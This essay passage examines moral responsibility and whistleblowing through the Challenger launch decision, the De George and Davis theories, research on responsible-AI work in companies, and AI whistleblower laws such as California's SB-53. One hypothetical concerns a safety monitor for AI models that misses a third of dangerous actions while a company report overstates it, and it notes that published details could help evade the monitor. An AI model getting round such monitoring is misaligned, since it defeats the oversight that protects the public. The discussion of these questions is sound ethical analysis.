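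A researcher who distrusts her laboratory can also justify staying by arguing that a less careful person might replace her. To test this argument honestly, she would have to consider how much credibility her presence gives the laboratory and how often she has changed a decision there.

A reviewer who signs a safety report without reading it, because a colleague always reads it closely, may make no difference to the outcome. Glover thinks it is unfair to let others push a car uphill without helping, because they have to push harder, but he does not see failing to vote as unfair in this way. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, replies that leaving others to do one's share may be wrong even if it gives them no extra work.

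Thompson argues that some faults are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them and take precautions. An executive can therefore be responsible without having foreseen that a particular drilling crew would skip a particular step. By that test, the Chernobyl operators had a good excuse for not knowing what a low reactivity margin could do, because the designers had not told them. Executives at General Motors had a poorer excuse. They may not have known about the ignition switch, but they could have expected that in a large company they would never hear about some known defects. A criminal court needs stronger proof of knowledge than a moral judgement does.

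### Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger launch

Roger Boisjoly was a senior engineer at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the solid-fuel boosters for the space shuttle. Rubber O-rings in the joints between the booster segments kept hot gas from escaping. In January 1985 he helped inspect the boosters from the coldest launch up to then and found that a great deal of gas had blown past the seals.

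Boisjoly warned his superiors in writing six months before the Challenger accident. On 22 July 1985 he wrote that unless Thiokol solved the O-ring problem soon, NASA might give the contract to a competitor "or there might be a flight failure", as GlobalSpec reports. Nine days later he sent a memo to Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, which DocsTeach's *Memo from R. M. Boisjoly to R. K. Lund* describes as raising the possibility of a disastrous O-ring failure. In *Ethical Decisions*, he later complained that the company's managers would let nothing interfere with making and shipping boosters.

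On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall overnight to 18°F (−8°C). According to Boisjoly, in *Telecon Meeting*, the engineers spent the day trying to persuade their managers to oppose any launch below 53°F (12°C). In a conference call with NASA that evening, Thiokol first recommended against launching. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's side left the call to talk privately. By Boisjoly's account, he and a colleague, Arnie Thompson, argued until the managers' cold stares convinced them it was useless. Jerry Mason, the general manager, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives voted to launch, and the engineers had no vote. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so a vice-president, Joe Kilminster, signed it. The next morning Challenger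 broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

McDonald's refusal shows that the replaceability excuse is only partly true. Someone else signed, and the shuttle flew. But because McDonald had refused before the launch, nobody could dismiss his account as hindsight when he told the presidential commission investigating the accident that Thiokol's engineers had opposed the launch.

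Boisjoly testified too. He recalls in *Post-Disaster Treatment* that he had about two hours alone to prepare his notes for the first closed hearing, on 14 February, while the company's publications department made professional slides for the managers. Thiokol then gave him a part in redesigning the seals, but colleagues presented his technical information to NASA, sometimes after changing it without his knowledge. He later found out that a company president had ordered staff to keep him away from NASA. He thought the company had done this subtly enough that it could still call him its seal redesign coordinator. He went on leave that year and did not return.

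Roger Boisjoly spent much of his later life lecturing on workplace ethics, according to the Online Ethics Center's *Roger Boisjoly*, and received an award for scientific freedom and responsibility in 1988. When he was asked whether he would testify again, knowing what it would do to him and his family, his answer was "an immediate yes", according to his *Closing Remarks*. The Online Ethics Center records that Bob Ebeling, a fellow engineer who had not confronted the managers on the night of the call, said on television ten years later that he should have done more. He may have been too hard on himself, since the engineers who did confront the managers failed to persuade them.

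Boisjoly called the managers' private discussion that night an unethical way to reach a decision. Diane Vaughan, the sociologist who described the normalisation of deviance, disagrees with him about what happened. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she rejects the view that managers knowingly broke the rules and risked lives to keep to a schedule. She found that over several years, engineers and managers at Thiokol and NASA had examined the damaged seals after flights, judged the risk acceptable and passed that judgement through formal reviews. Each decision seemed reasonable given the one before.

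On the last evening, Boisjoly and his colleagues were therefore asking managers to reverse a conclusion that the engineering staff had helped reach. They also lacked the kind of evidence NASA normally expected. Damage had occurred on a warm launch as well as a cold one, and Boisjoly could not quantify the danger.

If Vaughan is right, an engineer who waits until the night before a launch has to overcome years of signed reviews in a few hours. An objection would have had a better chance at an earlier review, when the company first agreed to call the damage acceptable. Her account makes it less plausible that everyone who approved the launch was wicked, but it does not clear Mason. He knew that the specialists opposed the launch, and he asked Lund to stop judging it as an engineer, which no routine at Thiokol required him to do.

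### When an employee should go public

Boisjoly noted in an essay on the Online Ethics Center site that he and his colleagues kept to their normal chain of command before the Challenger launch. Philosophers disagree about when an employee should go outside it.

Richard De George, who wrote the widely used textbook *Business Ethics*, argues that an employee may go public if the company's product or policy will do serious harm, she has told her immediate superior, and she has then tried every internal channel up to the board. He thinks she has a duty to go public only if she also has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to think that doing so will bring about the necessary changes.

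Michael Davis objected in "Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing" (1996) that this theory fits few of the people we admire as whistleblowers. They often fail to prevent the harm, and Boisjoly testified after the astronauts had died. Davis bases the duty on complicity instead. An employee should reveal what she has learned through her work if she belongs to the organisation voluntarily, believes it is doing serious moral wrong, and believes her own work will contribute to that wrong unless she speaks. Both beliefs must be justified and true. On this theory, Boisjoly had to testify because his silence would have helped Thiokol mislead the commission.

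In a hypothetical case, a researcher at an AI company tests a monitor, a program meant to detect a model's dangerous actions. The company's draft safety report says the monitor catches nearly all of them, but it misses a third in her tests. Her manager plans to publish the report unchanged and release the model next week.

| Question | De George | Davis |
|---|---|---|
| Why should she speak? | To prevent serious harm to the public | To stop her own work from contributing to a wrong |
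| Whom must she tell first? | Her manager, then each level up to the board | He sets no such condition |
| How much evidence does she need? | Documents that would convince an impartial observer | Enough to justify her belief, which must also be true |
| Does it matter whether speaking will help? | Yes, before it becomes a duty | No |
| What about a colleague on another team who hears of it? | She may have the same permission or duty | She has no duty, because her work doesn't support the false claim |

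De George would have the researcher write up her results, take them to her manager and then to the board, and ask someone independent to check them, since an outsider could not judge raw test logs. This might take her more than a week. Davis would ask whether the report relies on either her tests or her name. If it does, resigning quietly would not be enough, because the company could go on using her work to support a false claim. Publishing the details could show attackers how to get past the monitor, which is a reason to tell a regulator instead of a newspaper. Davis allows her to inform a suitable representative of the public.

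Her position is weaker if the report is accurate and she thinks the company is moving too fast. Well-informed colleagues may disagree with her, so an impartial observer might not be convinced, and it is unclear whether the company is doing wrong. She can still argue her view in public without disclosing anything confidential, but she has no duty to do so under either theory.

### How far AI staff can raise concerns

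The researcher's options depend on how her company treats objections. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who develop AI in companies. The studies concern responsible AI, the industry's term for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. In more than 120 of them, companies often gave this work lower priority than other development. Leaders frequently resisted requests for work that would cost money or delay a launch. Responsible AI jobs were often insecure, and some staff chose other work because it came with more time, colleagues and support.

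Before about 2022, the people who tested for unfair results were often a few enthusiasts acting on their own initiative. More recent studies describe dedicated posts, routine procedures and more staff who know why the work matters. Staff can therefore see more problems than before, but may not have gained the authority to act on them.

Most of this evidence comes from interviews. Deng and colleagues counted 106 interview studies, with an average of 27 participants, but only two controlled experiments and three studies that used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people at work. Only nine of the 161 studies included anyone from Asia. People explaining why they left work undone have a reason to blame their employer, and Bandura counts such blame as a form of moral disengagement. The number of studies that mention a problem also doesn't measure what proportion of companies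 have it. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, which gives them inside knowledge and a stake in the subject.

The workers with the least say are the annotators, who label the data AI systems learn from. Many work for outside contractors under tight deadlines. Deng and colleagues report that annotators have few ways to object when their instructions seem biased, so what they notice rarely reaches the people who design the system. Their position is more like that of frontline workers in a refinery or a bakery than the engineers' is.

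For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns, which ranged from bugs to military uses of their work. Insecure personal circumstances and company incentives limited what the engineers could do, and even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns.

Some problems go unreported because nobody recognises them. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 people who design or govern AI systems for combating human trafficking. Almost everyone in that field wants to prevent exploitation, but their professions and institutions influence which ethical problems they notice and act on. Someone looking for evidence to support a prosecution may treat a pattern in online advertisements as a useful lead, while someone who supports survivors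 may worry about whom the police will wrongly identify. Fourteen interviews can show how this happens but not how often. As with Vaughan's engineers, people may miss a problem because they have spent years learning to see it in one way. They are then being more honest when they say they did not know, but their ignorance does not always excuse them.

### Letters, resignations and legal protection

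AI employees have sometimes taken their concerns to the public. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it in May. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a letter asking AI companies to stop enforcing such agreements, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed. De George recommends roughly this order of steps. A joint letter gives its signatories some protection, because a company can isolate one critic more easily than 13, but a letter about principles contains nothing that outsiders can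 check.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans, the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that month. He left before his shares in the company had vested. Readers who suspected OpenAI's David Robinson of waiting until he had made his money would find it harder to suspect Coxon of the same. Giving up money is evidence that someone is sincere, but not that he is right about the risk. In Davis's terms, a general warning is whistleblowing only if it reveals something about the company that the employee learned at work.

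California has gone furthest among American states in protecting AI employees. Its law on advanced AI, SB-53, forbids developers to punish certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns within the company. The protection has several gaps:

- It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The researcher testing the monitor probably qualifies, but an engineer on a product team who noticed the same fault might not.
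- A catastrophic risk means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A danger to 20 people falls below the threshold.
- It protects reports to the authorities and to certain people within the company, but not to a journalist.

Other employees in California can rely on an older law that protects people who report breaches of the law, but it is little help when a dangerous practice is legal. In the European Union, the AI Act extends the general whistleblowing rules to breaches of the act. An employee there may go to the authorities without first reporting to her employer, whereas De George would require her to exhaust internal channels first. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect American AI workers who report dangers to public safety as well as breaches of the law.

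Even a strong law would have been hard to apply to Boisjoly's case, because he kept his job and title and Thiokol punished him by leaving him out of things. Under SB-53, an employee who sues over such treatment has to show that her report contributed to it, and does not have to prove that the developer meant to punish her. The developer must then prove that it would have acted the same way without the report. But she would still have to document the exclusion, and Boisjoly did not know at the time that anyone had ordered his.

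### Responsibility in proportion to power and knowledge

Boisjoly told engineers not to "just sit passively in meetings" when they could make a constructive contribution. Many would accept that as a standard for themselves. But when an employer makes it a rule for everyone, the company can ask the most junior tester after a failure why she did not speak up. Hospitals can do the same to junior doctors whom they have trained to question surgeons. The duty may be genuine, but the people least able to withstand the consequences of speaking up are then blamed for staying silent.

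Emphasising the system can also excuse people who have influence over it. A well-known AI researcher can choose her projects and attracts other recruits. If she blames a reckless release on competition between companies, she may be describing a real pressure, but she is also one of the people who act on it. Because she is hard to replace, "someone else would do it" is a weaker excuse for her than for an annotator whose contractor could fill the post in a day.

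One way to avoid both dangers is to make responsibility grow with a person's power and knowledge. At Thiokol, Lund had received Boisjoly's memo and had a vote on the launch, so he would bear a large share. Mason had heard the engineers' objections that evening and had more authority than Lund. Boisjoly knew more than either of them about the seals, but he had no vote and used most of the influence he had.

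The rule is harder to apply when one person has the knowledge and another has the power. The researcher with the failed tests can't stop the release, and the chief executive who could stop it hasn't seen her results. If responsibility requires both knowledge and power, neither person has much, and the problem of many hands returns. It seems better to give them different duties. The researcher should put what she knows in writing and make sure it reaches someone who can act. The chief executive should find out what the staff know and make it safe for them to say so, because otherwise a rule that ties blame to knowledge would give executives a reason to stay ignorant. This duty fits Thompson's test for ignorance, under which an executive who has arranged never to hear bad news is responsible for the arrangement.

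People also tend to underestimate their own power, especially when doing so excuses them. Thirty researchers who refuse together might delay a release that one alone may be unable to, so a researcher with serious doubts has reason to find out whether her colleagues share them, as far as confidentiality allows. It is fairer to expect the first refusal from someone senior. Glover remarks that a stand by somebody as famous as Bertrand Russell could have a great effect, whereas most people attract little attention. The head of a research team has more influence over her colleagues than a new recruit does, and usually more savings to live on if she loses her job.
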